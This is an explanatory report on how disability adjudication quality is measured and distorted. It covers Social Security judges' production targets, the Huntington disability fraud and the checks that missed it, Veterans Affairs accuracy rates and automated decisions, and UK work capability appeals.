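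Officials told GAO that most judges were already deciding 500 cases in 2007, but the agency had kept no record of the data behind the target. GAO found that only 43 per cent of judges had reached 500 that year, and 34 per cent in 2005. These figures include judges who worked part of the year or had other duties. In later years, 55 to 73 per cent of judges were available for hearings full-time all year. If the share was similar in 2007, and only those judges reached 500, then 59 to 78 per cent of them did. The officials may have been right about full-time judges, though many of these still fell short.

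A judge who works 40 hours a week, with holidays and four weeks' leave, works about 1,830 hours a year, or 3 hours 40 minutes for each of 500 cases. The average case file grew from 166 pages in fiscal year 2008 to 940 in 2020, but the agency kept the same target. A judge who spent all of that time reading a 940-page file would have about 14 seconds a page, though many pages are duplicates or administrative forms, and dismissals leave more time for other cases.

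The agency enforced the target mostly through supporting rules. By April 2017 it expected judges to schedule an average of 50 hearings a month. They also had to move cases through each stage on time, and a case counted as seriously late 30 days after the hearing. A judge who fell behind could lose permission to work from home, which judges in 11 of GAO's 13 discussion groups considered the main penalty.

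Formal penalties were less common. In fiscal years 2018 to 2020, managers sent 109 judges directives about late cases or scheduling. Between 2008 and 2020, the agency reprimanded 48 judges over productivity and eventually removed two of them. The Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Veterans Affairs had no such annual target for individual judges.

High output also became a concern after reports of improper decisions by some judges, among them David Daugherty, who closed far more cases than the target required. The agency reduced the number of cases it assigned to judges, and by 2021 a judge needed permission to exceed 700 cases, the top of the target range. This limit prevents the most extreme haste, but a judge who decides 600 cases may still rush them.

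In 2014 a House committee's staff called the target baseless and asked the agency to suspend it and study how long cases take. The agency declined. The judges' union commissioned its own study, but only 31 judges took part, none chosen at random, and the union later said it couldn't vouch for the results. GAO did not measure how long cases take either, and Federal Times' *Set up to fail* (2021) quoted the union's president expressing disappointment about that.

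GAO recommended that the agency review the target regularly and find out whether it was reasonable. The agency broadly agreed in 2021, but by August 2024 it had rejected the need for regular review, according to GAO's page tracking its response. However, a 2022 union agreement ended the scheduling condition for working from home, and another agreement limited how many very large files a judge could have in one day.

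Officials said in 2024 that most judges had recently missed the target because there were too few hearings to schedule, and that the agency was not holding them to it. They added that the target could matter again if appeals increased. Appeals could increase if the state agencies worked faster, because they would deny more claims each year and probably prompt more requests for hearings.

### The judges' lawsuit over the target

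The Association of Administrative Law Judges and three judges sued in 2013. They argued that the production target interfered with their independence because it pushed judges towards grants, which need less explanation than denials and so take less time.

The federal appeals judge Richard Posner, writing for the majority in *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Colvin*, rejected this argument (Posner, 2015). He assumed for the sake of argument that the target was a quota and that it had raised the grant rate. But the agency wanted faster decisions and was under pressure to spend less on benefits. Posner held that the Administrative Procedure Act gives judges no remedy for the unintended side effects of a genuine production quota. The argument would have had merit if the agency had set the quota to obtain more grants.

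Posner compared the judges to a worker who removes bones from chickens on a production line. If the line speeds up, the worker may leave more bone in each chicken, but nobody would call this interference with independent decisions. The comparison makes sense as an account of the worker's rights, though it is less reassuring for claimants, who have to live with the lower quality. Posner also thought that an order to end every hearing within 15 minutes might deny claimants due process.

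Kenneth Ripple, another judge on the panel, agreed with the result but objected to the test because it would require a court to investigate officials' motives whenever a judge challenged a management decision. He thought Congress had kept such disputes between federal employees and their managers out of the courts, and had kept for itself the job of watching for serious damage to judges' independence.

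The courts dismissed the case before trial, so they never established whether the target had changed any decisions. According to Courthouse News, the union's president, Randall Frye, had told the Associated Press that he had never granted a claim just to finish it faster and could not name a judge who had. Judges have little reason to admit doing so, but he gave no example to support the union's claim.

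### How a count can distort decisions

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments rely on them for control. The number of cases a judge closes may be a fair guide to effort when it isn't a target, but a judge who has a target to meet can raise the number in ways that don't help claimants.

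Suppose, for illustration, that a denial takes a judge 4.5 hours and a grant takes 3, and that the judge would normally grant half of all claims. In 1,830 hours the judge would close 488 cases, 12 short of the target of 500. The judge could reach the target by granting 56 per cent of claims, about 30 more than half, or by spending about five minutes less on each case. A small loss of care can therefore raise the count as much as 30 unjustified grants, and it may not show in the judge's grant rate.

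Many judges gave up their own time instead. In GAO's survey, 38 of 54 judges had worked unpaid or given up annual leave in the previous year. The survey covered only six hearing offices, so it doesn't show how common this was nationally.

Production targets are also likely to make case records less complete. The agency counts a case once even if it takes two hearings. If Carl's hospital report is missing, a judge who orders it and holds a second hearing spends extra hours without adding to the count. The evidence that judges skip such steps is their own testimony. Judges in eight of GAO's discussion groups said that pressure to decide quickly could harm quality, and one judge felt forced to "cut corners".

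Thin records would probably lead to more denials. In the 1982 study, judges granted far fewer claims when the agency removed the later medical evidence. A production target could therefore cause wrongful denials because evidence is missing and wrongful grants because judges are rushed, while the overall grant rate hardly changes.

The evidence that time pressure leads judges to grant more claims is weak, though it goes a little beyond testimony. One judge told GAO that under constant pressure "more decisions will be favorable because they are quicker". Posner noted evidence that judges who decide the most cases also grant a larger share of them. This pattern could arise without any target, because favorable decisions are quicker and a judge who already grants many claims will finish more cases in the same time. Judges' average grant rate also fell after 2010 while the target stayed the same,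 so other influences must have been stronger.

Timing offers a better test. The count starts again each October, so a judge with 485 decisions in early September has a reason to hurry that a judge with 560 does not. If the target leads judges to grant more claims, those just short of 500 should grant a larger share in September than in other months, and a larger share than colleagues who have already passed it. Comparing each judge with their own record accounts for generous judges being faster anyway. But a judge might finish the easy grants first and leave the hard cases until October, which would change the order of decisions but not their results.

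The count also depends on other people's work. Only 38 per cent of full-time judges met the target in 2016, according to a newspaper column republished by NOSSCR, an organisation of claimants' representatives. GAO found that 81 per cent met it in 2019, after the agency hired almost 700 decision writers, but only 18 per cent did in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted hearings. Changes in judges' diligence can't explain such large swings in so short a time.

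Decision writers also have a production target. In 2017 the agency set their minimum output at 70 per cent of the national average, and by 2019 it had raised this to 95 per cent. Judges in seven discussion groups said they often received drafts with errors, and that a bad draft could take hours to fix. A writer who meets the target by hurrying leaves the judge to correct the mistakes. The minimum is also so close to the average, and rises with it, that a writer can fall below it without slowing down if others speed up.

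### Whether output and quality can rise together

Ray and Lubbers argue that the Appeals Council's error codes and training improved both speed and quality. In fiscal year 2011 the Council's 1,269 employees handled about 100 requests for review each. Two years later 1,210 employees handled about 146 each. The Council also reported that new training had cut the time new staff needed to become proficient from 18 months to about five.

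This is plausible, because good training can remove wasted effort as well as mistakes. But these are output figures for the Council's staff, who review files, and they don't show that judges can hold more hearings without losing quality. As evidence of better decisions, Ray and Lubbers give the rates at which the Council and the courts sent cases back:

| Fiscal year | Council remands, as a share of cases it completed | Court remands, as a share of new court cases |
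|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 21.8% | 49.5% |
| 2011 | 21.2% | 43.7% |
| 2012 | 18.6% | 40.4% |
| 2013 | 17.1% | 37.2% |
| 2014 | 14.3% | 47.4% |

The Council's falling remand rate could mean that judges were making fewer mistakes, or that Council employees, who were handling nearly 50% more cases, were missing more of them. The courts are a more independent check, and their remand rate also fell while the Council's output was rising, but in 2014 it returned almost to its 2010 level. The courts' rate compares remands with new cases filed in the same year, so it can also change when the number of new lawsuits does.

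## The Huntington disability fraud and the checks that missed it

David Daugherty, a Social Security judge in Huntington, West Virginia, easily met his production target. In 2010 he decided 1,375 cases and granted all but four. Many of his grants were part of a fraud in which Eric Conn, a lawyer in eastern Kentucky, supplied false medical evidence and paid the judge. The fullest public account is the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Social Security Disability Benefits* (2014), the record of an October 2013 hearing at which Senator Tom Coburn presented the findings of a two-year investigation.

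### How the scheme worked

If Carl had been one of Conn's clients, he would first have signed a waiver that, wherever he lived, sent his case to a small hearing office in Prestonsburg, Kentucky. Judges from Huntington travelled there once a month, so one of them would get the case. The agency's rules required cases to be assigned to judges in rotation, but Daugherty sometimes took Conn's cases before anyone had assigned them. If a case had already gone to a colleague, he used the computer system to reassign it to himself.

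Each month Daugherty phoned Conn's office with the names of clients he was ready to approve and said whether each needed evidence of a physical or a mental impairment. Conn's staff typed up the names as the "DB list", after the judge's nickname. The lists that investigators obtained, from June 2006 to July 2010, name 1,823 people. One is labelled "OTR", short for "on the record", which means a decision from the file without a hearing.

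Conn then arranged the medical evidence. His main doctor for physical complaints, Frederic Huffnagle, saw up to 35 clients a day in a suite at the law office. The most important document was a form describing the client's residual functional capacity. Conn had 15 versions filled in before the doctor saw anyone and rotated through them as clients arrived, changing only the name and Social Security number. Carl's form would therefore have had nothing to do with his back. Daugherty's decisions routinely cited only the reports from Conn's doctors and found the client "limited to less than sedentary work at best", a finding that normally leads to benefits being granted.

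According to Conn's plea agreement, he paid Daugherty between $8,000 and $14,000 a month from late 2004 until spring 2011. Each list averaged about 36 people, so he paid roughly $220 to $380 per client. Conn's fees for the listed cases averaged about $2,500, and the lifetime benefits averaged about $300,000.

Coburn blamed pressure from Congress and the agency to clear the hearings backlog. That pressure can't have started the scheme, because the payments began about three years before the agency set its production target. It may well have helped the scheme last, since managers had little reason to question a judge who closed so many cases.

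### The warning signs before 2011

Debra Bice, the agency's chief judge, told the Senate that about 1,500 judges handled more than 800,000 cases a year, or a little over 530 each (*Statement of Debra Bice*, 2013). Daugherty handled about two and a half times that average. The table lists this and the other signs available before the *Wall Street Journal* reported on Conn and Daugherty in May 2011.

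| Sign | Value | Who could see it | Why nothing followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1,375 cases in 2010, third highest in the country | Colleagues and managers at every level | High output counted as success |
| Grant rate | 99.7 per cent in 2010 | Anyone with the agency's figures for each judge | Many judges had high rates, and the rules limited reviews aimed at one judge |
| Cases from one lawyer | About 36 listed clients a month, perhaps a third of his 2010 caseload | Staff who handled assignments, and the office's chief judge | The chief judge did not stop it |
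| Decisions without a hearing | Up to 52 people on a monthly list | Office staff and managers | The agency encouraged judges to skip hearings when they thought the file was enough |
| Identical medical forms | 97 clients with exactly the same limits | Daugherty, Conn's staff, and anyone who compared the files | Reviewers normally read one claim at a time |

Daugherty saw that the similar forms were a risk and, according to the plea agreement, told Conn to make the false reports more varied. He was also rarely in the office. The House Oversight Committee's *Systemic Waste and Abuse at the Social Security Administration* records that colleagues complained for decades about his attendance, "sham hearings" and collusion with claimants' representatives.

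The agency's own reviews were unlikely to catch the fraud. As the SSA Office of the Inspector General reported in 2012, the agency did not complete its first annual random review of judges' grants before payment until fiscal year 2011, the last year of the scheme. Regulations from 1998 also barred it from selecting grants for that kind of review based on who had decided them. The rule was meant to stop the agency from pressuring judges, as it had in the Bellmon Review.

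The agency could still study a particular judge's decisions after they had taken effect, but it did so only seven times in fiscal year 2011. The year before, 259 judges had granted more than 80 per cent of the claims they decided, so a high grant rate alone would not have given staff a reason to put Daugherty near the top of the list of judges to study.

### The staff who reported it

Sarah Carver, a senior case technician in Huntington, and Jennifer Griffith, the master docket clerk, gave such a reason. The Senate committee's exhibits include emails that both women sent to the office's manager in 2007. According to Coburn, staff repeatedly told the office's chief judge, Charlie Andrus, about the assignments over ten years, and he never put an end to them.

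Some information had also reached officials outside the Huntington office, but the arrangement with Conn continued. The exhibits include an inspector general's report to Congress on the office with a 2002 file number, a December 2002 letter from the regional chief judge to headquarters, and an undated draft letter from headquarters to Daugherty.

The people who could have acted benefited from the office's high output. Huntington became the second most productive hearing office in the country, and some of its managers received bonuses. The agency asked Andrus to mentor other judges and then promoted him to assistant regional chief judge.

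Andrus suspected that Carver was behind the newspaper story. He and Conn had someone follow and film her on days she worked from home, hoping to get her dismissed for breaking remote-work rules. They never caught her doing anything wrong, and the agency put Andrus on leave when it learned of the surveillance. Griffith had left the agency by the time she and Carver testified in 2013. The two women also sued Conn and others on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act, which gives whistleblowers a share of any money recovered.

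### A random sample of grants

The 2011 review covered 3,692 grants, a little under 1 per cent of the year's total. At that rate, a full year's sample would have included about 11 of Daugherty's 1,371 grants, and only three or four of those would have come from a DB list.

A reviewer who read one of Daugherty's grants would probably have objected that the decision was short and relied on a single doctor. But the Appeals Council took up 813 of the 3,692 grants, or 22 per cent, so a few more thinly reasoned decisions would not have looked unusual. The agency also didn't count the results by judge. If it had, and nine of Daugherty's 11 grants had been faulty, he would have stood out clearly from the average. Even then, the agency would probably have responded with training, since poor reasoning is much more common than bribery.

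The sample could have exposed the forms if someone had compared them with one another. At the same sampling rate, it would have included about 15 of the 1,823 listed grants over four years. With so few versions of the form in use, at least two of the 15 would almost certainly have matched. But those files could easily have gone to different reviewers in different years, so the agency would have needed to store the answers as data and search for duplicates.

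Coburn considered it nearly impossible for two honest forms to match. The physical form asked about 22 activities with four possible answers each, which allows more than 17 trillion combinations. Honest matches are more likely than that number suggests, because someone who can't stoop probably can't crawl either, and a doctor may answer some questions out of habit. Matches between doctors are much stronger evidence, since two doctors are unlikely to share the same habits across so many questions. Of 102 forms signed by David Herr, another of Conn's doctors, 94 per cent were identical to forms Huffnagle had signed.

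### A test of case assignment

Comparing assignments would have been quicker and cheaper, and would have required no medical judgment. If an office with eight judges receives 50 cases a month from one lawyer, each judge should get about six under rotation, with a standard deviation of 2.3. A judge who received 36 would be 13 standard deviations above the expected number, so one month's records would be enough to rule out luck.

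The analyst would still have to look for an innocent explanation. A judge who did most of the travelling to Prestonsburg would hear more of Conn's clients, so the fair comparison is among cases heard there. The analyst would also have to exclude remands and other exceptions to rotation.

The test needs records of both the first assignment and any later reassignment. When Daugherty took a case before anyone had assigned it, the records would presumably have shown him as its first judge, and his share of Conn's cases would have looked too high. When he reassigned a colleague's case to himself, a test based only on first assignments would have missed it. A log showing who made each reassignment would have revealed those cases.

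### Comparing pairs of lawyers and judges

Repeating the same count for every lawyer and judge who often shared cases would have identified Conn and Daugherty even if no one had suspected them. Comparing grant rates would have been less useful. Daugherty granted nearly everything, so Conn's clients did hardly any better before him than other lawyers' clients did. The pair were unusual in how many cases they shared and how often Daugherty relied on a report that Conn had paid for.

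A lawyer and judge who colluded more cautiously would be harder to detect. If the judge in the example took only two extra cases a month, the total after a year would be 99 instead of the expected 75, or about three standard deviations higher. Among, say, 30,000 pairs of lawyers and judges, around 40 would reach that level by chance. Investigators could check that many pairs against the reassignment log and the medical evidence, but it would be unfair to accuse anyone on the count alone.

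Of the three checks, the assignment test would have caught the scheme soonest, but only if the results had gone to someone outside Huntington, because Andrus already knew what they would show.

### Why the grant rate did not prove fraud

Chance can't explain 1,371 grants in 1,375 cases, but an honest judge who is generous or careless can also have a very high approval rate. The House Oversight Committee describes another judge, Harry Taylor, who approved 94 per cent of his cases. An internal review found that most of his decisions contained expert assessments inconsistent with his conclusions, and colleagues complained that he slept during hearings. Those are serious complaints about quality, but not evidence that anyone paid him.

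A corrupt judge can also have an ordinary grant rate. At the average pace of the DB lists, about 437 of Daugherty's 1,375 cases in a year would have been Conn's. If Daugherty had granted all of those and half of the rest, his overall rate would have been 66 per cent, about the national average at the time.

### Prosecutions and new monitoring

In December 2013 the Senate agreed to let the committee share its Huntington records with law enforcement (LegiScan, *US SR315*, 2013). Conn pleaded guilty in 2017 to stealing government money and paying illegal gratuities. He fled before sentencing, was caught in Honduras, and received prison terms totalling 27 years. Daugherty pleaded guilty to accepting gratuities and was sentenced to four years. A jury convicted Alfred Bradley Adkins, a psychologist who had signed pre-filled forms, and he received 25 years. Andrus received six months for conspiring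 to retaliate against Carver.

The agency set up a system to monitor judges for unusual patterns that the grant rate does not show, including high output, many decisions without a hearing and frequent cases with the same representative. Fraud by doctors was a separate weakness. GAO found in a later audit that the agency was still vulnerable to it and was having trouble carrying out its new detection projects.

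### The former clients' claims

Federal law requires the agency to decide a claim again if there is reason to believe fraud was involved, and to disregard any evidence it has reason to believe is fraudulent. In 2015 the agency began reopening the claims of about 1,500 of Conn's former clients. It excluded all the evidence Conn had submitted from four doctors: Huffnagle, Herr, Adkins and Srinivas Ammisetty. Clients could offer other evidence of their condition at the time of the original grant, but could not argue that their own doctor's report was genuine. Roughly half lost their benefits.

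Many of the people who kept their benefits had presumably been disabled despite the false form in their file. Some of those who lost their benefits may have been disabled too. They had to prove what their health had been years earlier, and Conn had destroyed a warehouse full of files and more than three million pages after the scandal broke. If Carl's old treatment notes were among them, the fraud would have deprived him of the evidence he needed to keep his benefits.

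In *Hicks v. Commissioner of Social Security* (2018), the federal appeals court for Kentucky and neighbouring states held that the agency had denied these claimants due process. It applied the *Mathews* test and concluded that the claimants must have a chance to answer the claim that their evidence was fraudulent. Two other federal appeals courts reached similar conclusions in *Jaxson v. Saul* (2020) and *Kirk v. Commissioner of Social Security* (2021).

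The committee's figures give some support to the courts' view. They make every form from these doctors suspect, but about a tenth of Huffnagle's forms and a quarter of Adkins's did not match the common versions. Some of those may have been honest assessments, and others may have been false reports that Conn had varied on Daugherty's advice. A reviewer could tell them apart only by looking at the individual files.

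Many former clients had not sued within the 60-day limit. In *Potter v. Commissioner of Social Security* (2021), the court that decided *Hicks* let some of them go ahead with their suits because an earlier proposed class action had paused the deadline. The agency's instructions now require judges to consider a claimant's objection before they disregard evidence as fraudulent. A claimant whose objection succeeds gets the report back into the file but must still persuade a judge that they were disabled at the time.

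## Accuracy rates the Department of Veterans Affairs reports for its claims

The Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA), part of the Department of Veterans Affairs, makes the first decisions on veterans' disability claims. The Board of Veterans' Appeals hears appeals against those decisions, and its own accuracy figure proved unreliable. In fiscal year 2026 VBA completed a record 3,111,399 claims, and the department put its accuracy at 94 per cent, according to AM 1180 Radio's *VA Processes Record Number Of Veterans Disability Claims In 2026*. But NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes*, which also used the department's data, reported the same year that only about 83 per cent of claims were free of error.

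The figures differ because one counts medical conditions and the other counts whole claims. Social Security either finds a claimant disabled or doesn't, but VBA can find a veteran partly disabled. For each condition in a claim, VBA decides whether it is connected with military service and rates its severity from 0 to 100 per cent. VBA calls each condition an issue.

### How the national review works

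VBA began its Systematic Technical Accuracy Review (STAR) in October 1998. At first, the staff who judged a regional office's accuracy also processed claims there and reported to the managers responsible for those claims, according to GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2001). By 2018 VBA had a separate team in Nashville, with 12 analysts and six senior reviewers. The department's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) audited the team's work in *The STAR Program Has Not Adequately Identified and Corrected Claims-Processing Deficiencies* (2020).

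Each month, VBA draws a random sample of the claims it completed the previous month. A claim is complete once staff have decided it and told the veteran, so an error may already have affected a payment. An analyst checks each file against a checklist, which by 2020 had 16 elements and 166 categories. The checklist covers how staff gathered the evidence, rated the conditions and authorised the result.

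The analyst sorts mistakes into two kinds. A benefit-entitlement error violates a regulation or other directive and affects or could affect the outcome. An example is rating a veteran's psoriasis at 0 per cent when the evidence supports 10. A procedural deficiency, such as scheduling an unnecessary re-examination, generally does not affect the outcome. Only benefit-entitlement errors lower the accuracy rate.

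When an analyst records a benefit-entitlement error, a senior reviewer reads the relevant documents and confirms or removes the error. If the error stands, the regional office has 30 days to begin a correction. In 2018, claims that the analyst had passed got no second review beyond occasional spot checks, so second reviews could often raise the accuracy rate but rarely lower it. VBA introduced a formal second review for passed claims in October 2019.

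The Veterans Benefits Administration publishes its accuracy rates in weekly reports, as averages for the past three and twelve months. It designed the sample to give a margin of error of 5 percentage points for a year's reviews. Its Systematic Technical Accuracy Review (STAR) program completed 2,783 reviews in one quarter of 2018. At that pace, the margin for the national claim-based rate would be under one point, so the 5-point target presumably applies to individual regional offices.

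An office's reported accuracy could also fall because of another office's mistake. Since fiscal year 2016, several offices have been able to work on the same claim, and STAR attributed errors to the last one that handled it. GAO concluded that VBA's accuracy and timeliness measures did not adequately capture how well each office performed.

### Counting issues or whole claims

Suppose a veteran claims for a knee, a shoulder, asthma, hearing loss and depression. If VBA has a 95 per cent chance of deciding each issue correctly, and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole claim is free of error is:

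0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

The Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA) has calculated both an issue-based and a claim-based accuracy rate since fiscal year 2013. The same set of decisions would produce an issue-based rate of 95 per cent and a claim-based rate of 77 per cent.

| | Issues without an error | Claims without an error |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 96.0% | 91.0% |
| 2025 | 93.1% | 81.1% |
| 2026 | 94.0% | about 83% |

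The 2025 figures are twelve-month averages from the Veterans Benefits Administration's *Detailed Claims Data* page, and the 2017 figures come from the agency's data for the same measures. If errors were independent, the 2025 rates would imply about 2.9 issues per claim. The true average is probably higher, because a careless decider or a muddled file can cause errors on several issues in one claim.

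Issue-based accuracy fell by three percentage points between 2017 and 2025, while claim-based accuracy fell by ten. The same rough model gives about 2.3 issues per claim in 2017. If that number had stayed the same, claim-based accuracy would have fallen only to about 85 per cent. So about two-thirds of the drop would come from lower accuracy on each issue, and the rest from claims having more issues.

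The issue-based rate is fairer for comparing deciders, because a claim with ten issues has ten chances to go wrong. A veteran waiting for a letter is more likely to care about the claim-based rate. GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* makes clear that the 93.95 per cent accuracy the department reported to Congress in April 2026 was the issue-based rate. The 94 per cent it announced in October is almost certainly the same measure. About 17 per cent of claims contained errors, though someone who read that announcement could easily conclude that the share was 6 per cent. If the 17 per cent rate applies to all the year's claims, roughly 530,000 had at least one error.

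Neither rate measures how much harm an error does. A missed 10 per cent rating for one finger may not change a veteran's payment, but it counts as much as a mistake that costs someone thousands of dollars a year.

### When auditors rechecked the reviews

For the 2020 audit, the inspector general's staff rechecked 100 of the 2,783 STAR reviews from July to September 2018. They took 50 from the reviews that had recorded errors or comments and 50 from those that had found no error, then weighted the results. Because STAR had chosen the claims at random, the audit directly tested the accuracy rate.

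STAR had found benefit-entitlement errors in 355 of the claims, or 13 per cent. The auditors estimated that another 777 contained such an error even though STAR had passed them. Adding the two groups gives:

(355 + 777) ÷ 2,783 ≈ 41 per cent

By the auditors' standard, then, only about 59 per cent of the claims were free of error, compared with 87 per cent by STAR's. The estimate is imprecise because the auditors reread only 50 passed claims. Their 90 per cent confidence interval puts the total error rate between 31 and 50 per cent, though even 31 is more than twice what STAR found. (This calculation gives every reviewed claim equal weight and assumes that STAR's own 355 findings were correct.)

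One of the missed errors concerned a veteran with asthma who needed an inhaler every day. The STAR analyst had found nothing wrong, but the daily need for an inhaler entitled the veteran to a higher rating from 2002 to 2017, worth more than $52,000 in back payments.

The official in charge of STAR's quality assurance agreed that analysts had missed deficiencies, so the gap wasn't just a difference of opinion, although the auditors may have been stricter than the law required in some cases. Claims processors had to complete 40 hours of training a year, while the analysts who checked their work averaged 19. The official said training had declined as STAR came under pressure to review more cases.

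Like the Board's reviewers, STAR's reviewers worked for the organisation whose accuracy they measured. The clearest effect in the audit was that they had little power over the regional offices, which answered to a different part of VBA. The official said STAR had "no teeth" to make the offices treat corrections as a priority. The auditors estimated that offices handled 82 per cent of the required corrections late, inaccurately or without the proper notes. For 46 per cent of the required corrections, the final correction was wrong.

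VBA agreed to most of the recommendations, so STAR may catch more errors now than it did in 2018. Better reviewing could explain some of the fall in published accuracy after 2017. But Lisa Van Haeren, who runs the inspector general's audits, told NOTUS in 2026 that VBA uses a limited checklist and that "we find a higher error rate". The department told critics of its method that it uses a statistically significant random sample. Random sampling answers complaints about how VBA chooses claims to review, but it doesn't help reviewers notice errors in them.

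### Audits of particular kinds of claim

Most of the inspector general's other audits target particular types of claim, so their error rates can be much higher than the rates VBA reports without contradicting them.

Before VBA cuts a veteran's benefits, it must notify the veteran and allow 60 days to send evidence against the cut. VA OIG (2026) reported in August that claims processors did not always follow these rules. An inspector general's audit found errors in a third of reduction cases, according to American Legion Department of California's *One Third of Veteran Disability Reduction Cases Had Errors*. That figure could be consistent with an error rate of 17 per cent across all claims. If reduction cases made up 5 per cent of claims, to take an illustrative figure, the error rate for all other claims would be about 16 per cent.

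Small samples add to the uncertainty. MOAA's *VA's Automated Benefits System Made Errors* says a 2023 audit found errors in 27 per cent of automated high blood pressure claims, but the auditors checked only 60 claims, according to Fox News. Even if those were chosen at random, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points.

*Errors in disability cases for 'painful scars' resulted in overpayment* (Barrett, 2026) reported that 17,900 cases between June 2024 and May 2025 had at least one error each. These cases are about 0.6 per cent of a year's claims, but that figure would understate VBA's overall error rate because the audit covered only one condition.

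The audits also differ in whether they count errors that cost nothing. VBA's rating software applies fixed rules and warns staff when an entry doesn't fit them, but staff can override it. FedScoop reported that nearly 10,000 overrides between April and September 2024 were unwarranted or poorly justified. According to VA OIG, the resulting improper payments and unnecessary examinations cost only about $67,200. Errors in claims from veterans who said they could not hold a job were far more expensive. VA OIG (2024) estimated that these errors led VBA to underpay veterans by $84.7 million and overpay them by at least $9.8 million.

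Some errors are hard for any file reviewer to find. VBA increasingly relies on contractors to examine veterans, and GAO found significant gaps in VBA's oversight of the quality of these exams, according to Legis1. If a doctor forgets to test how far a knee bends, the rating may be wrong, and a reviewer who has only the doctor's report may well miss the error.

### Automated decisions

An audit of automated payments to survivors shows how much the reported accuracy rate depends on what counts as an error. VBA began automating some decisions on these payments in May 2020. Software reads scanned documents such as death certificates and applies fixed rules to decide whether a veteran's death was connected with military service. If a claim meets all the rules, the system can grant it, authorise the payment and write the letter without human involvement. It sends the remaining claims to staff,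 so it never denies one.

VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined 160 of about 8,100 automated grants from September 2023 to August 2024. The evidence supported most of the grants, though at least 2 per cent led to improper payments, totalling at least $2.7 million. At least 8,000 grants had a legal or procedural deficiency, usually because the decision or letter did not list all the evidence or the findings in the survivor's favour. The accuracy rate was at most 98 per cent counting only payment errors, but about 1 per cent when legal and procedural deficiencies are included.

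VBA's own reviews could not have produced the lower figure, because their checklist for automated decisions leaves out most of the legal and procedural requirements that reviewers check when staff decide a claim. It covers whether the software extracted the data properly and was right to grant the claim. Comparing the two accuracy rates would therefore favor the software. A VBA analyst reported the incomplete evidence lists in April 2020, and VBA closed the report the same month without fixing them. Software repeats a fault like this in almost every decision, so reviewers could find it in a few files if it were on their checklist.

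VBA objected to the audit's method because the auditors had deliberately included extra cases involving high blood pressure. The auditors answered that early tests had suggested a higher risk in those cases, but that they had not concluded such claims were more prone to error. VBA's quality staff agreed with the individual errors the auditors had identified. In March 2025, after seeing the preliminary findings, VBA removed from its manual a requirement for longer explanations, which at least 7,900 of the decisions had failed to meet. Later decisions will therefore have fewer deficiencies, even if the software writes the same text.

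Automation has a smaller role in disability claims. The main tool gathers and summarises evidence, and a person sets the rating, according to The War Horse, a news site that covers the military. The department told the site that it had indefinitely paused a planned tool that would propose ratings. Margarita Devlin, a senior VBA official, credited AI tools with the rise in accuracy to 93.95 per cent, but the thousands of claims processors VBA hired after 2022 were also gaining experience over the same period. In *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026), staff said that the tool makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits. VBA could test whether the tool improves accuracy by giving staff its summaries for a random half of claims and comparing the errors in the two halves.

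### Faster decisions and more denials

VBA cut its backlog from more than 400,000 claims in March 2024 to about 70,000 in 2026. Employees told NOTUS that the pressure to produce was causing mistakes. VBA denied 35 per cent of claims in fiscal year 2024 and 39 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. In that quarter it completed nearly 30,000 more claims than in the same period two years earlier, but granted 9,000 fewer.

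The higher denial rate alone doesn't show whether hurried staff refused valid claims, and neither do the published accuracy rates, because they combine grants and denials. Disabled American Veterans, a veterans' organisation, has asked the inspector general to examine how VBA calculates its error rates. Repeating the 2018 recheck on denials alone would be a good way to examine them. If STAR still missed errors in about a third of the claims it passed, rereading roughly 330 passed denials would measure that share to within 5 percentage points.

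## Appeal results as a measure of quality: UK disability benefits

Appeal results look more trustworthy than the accuracy rates that the Department of Veterans Affairs reports, because they come from an independent body rather than the department's own reviewers. From April to June 2026, British tribunals changed the decision in 60 per cent of the social security appeals they cleared at a hearing, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). Claimants choose which decisions to appeal, and most decisions never reach a tribunal, so this rate does not show that the government gets most of its disability decisions wrong.

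### From assessment to tribunal

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses the Work Capability Assessment to decide how far a health condition limits someone's ability to work. The assessment applies to people claiming Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit for working-age people, or Employment and Support Allowance (ESA), which for new claimants depends on past National Insurance contributions.

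If Carl lived in Britain, he would fill in a questionnaire about everyday activities. A healthcare professional working for a private contractor would then assess him, either from the papers or by speaking to him in person, by phone or by video. The contractor only makes a recommendation, and a DWP official decides.

*Background information*, DWP's guide to its ESA statistics, sets out three possible results. A claimant who scores fewer than 15 points for difficulties with the listed activities is normally "fit for work". One who scores 15 or more has "limited capability for work" and must prepare for a job. A claimant who meets stricter criteria has no work requirements and usually gets extra money. Suppose the assessor gives Carl 9 points for trouble standing and sitting and none for his depression, so DWP finds him fit for work.

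A claimant can ask for a mandatory reconsideration, in which the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) looks at the decision again, and then appeal to a tribunal. Since a High Court ruling in July 2020, many Employment and Support Allowance claimants whom DWP finds fit for work at their first assessment have been able to go straight to the tribunal. Universal Credit claimants must still ask for reconsideration first, according to Advicenow's *The work capability assessment appeal process*.

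The tribunal makes a fresh decision and can hear Carl in person. It must consider his condition as it was when DWP decided, so a new scan matters only for what it shows about his back at that time. A successful appeal is therefore somewhat better evidence of an early mistake than a grant by an American judge, who can take later worsening into account.

### The latest figures

DWP made 4.6 million Work Capability Assessment decisions for Universal Credit between April 2019 and February 2026, according to Leighton and Bentley's *Universal Credit Work Capability Assessment statistics, April 2019 to March 2026* (2026). The department found 12 per cent of claimants fit for work and placed 72 per cent in the group with no work requirements.

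Recent decisions have been much less favourable to claimants. In the three months to February 2026, DWP found about 24 per cent of claimants fit for work. Among those not moving over from ESA, the share with no work requirements fell from about 70 per cent to 54 per cent in a year. The change therefore can't be explained by the many earlier decisions on people moving from ESA, who often kept their old result without a new assessment.

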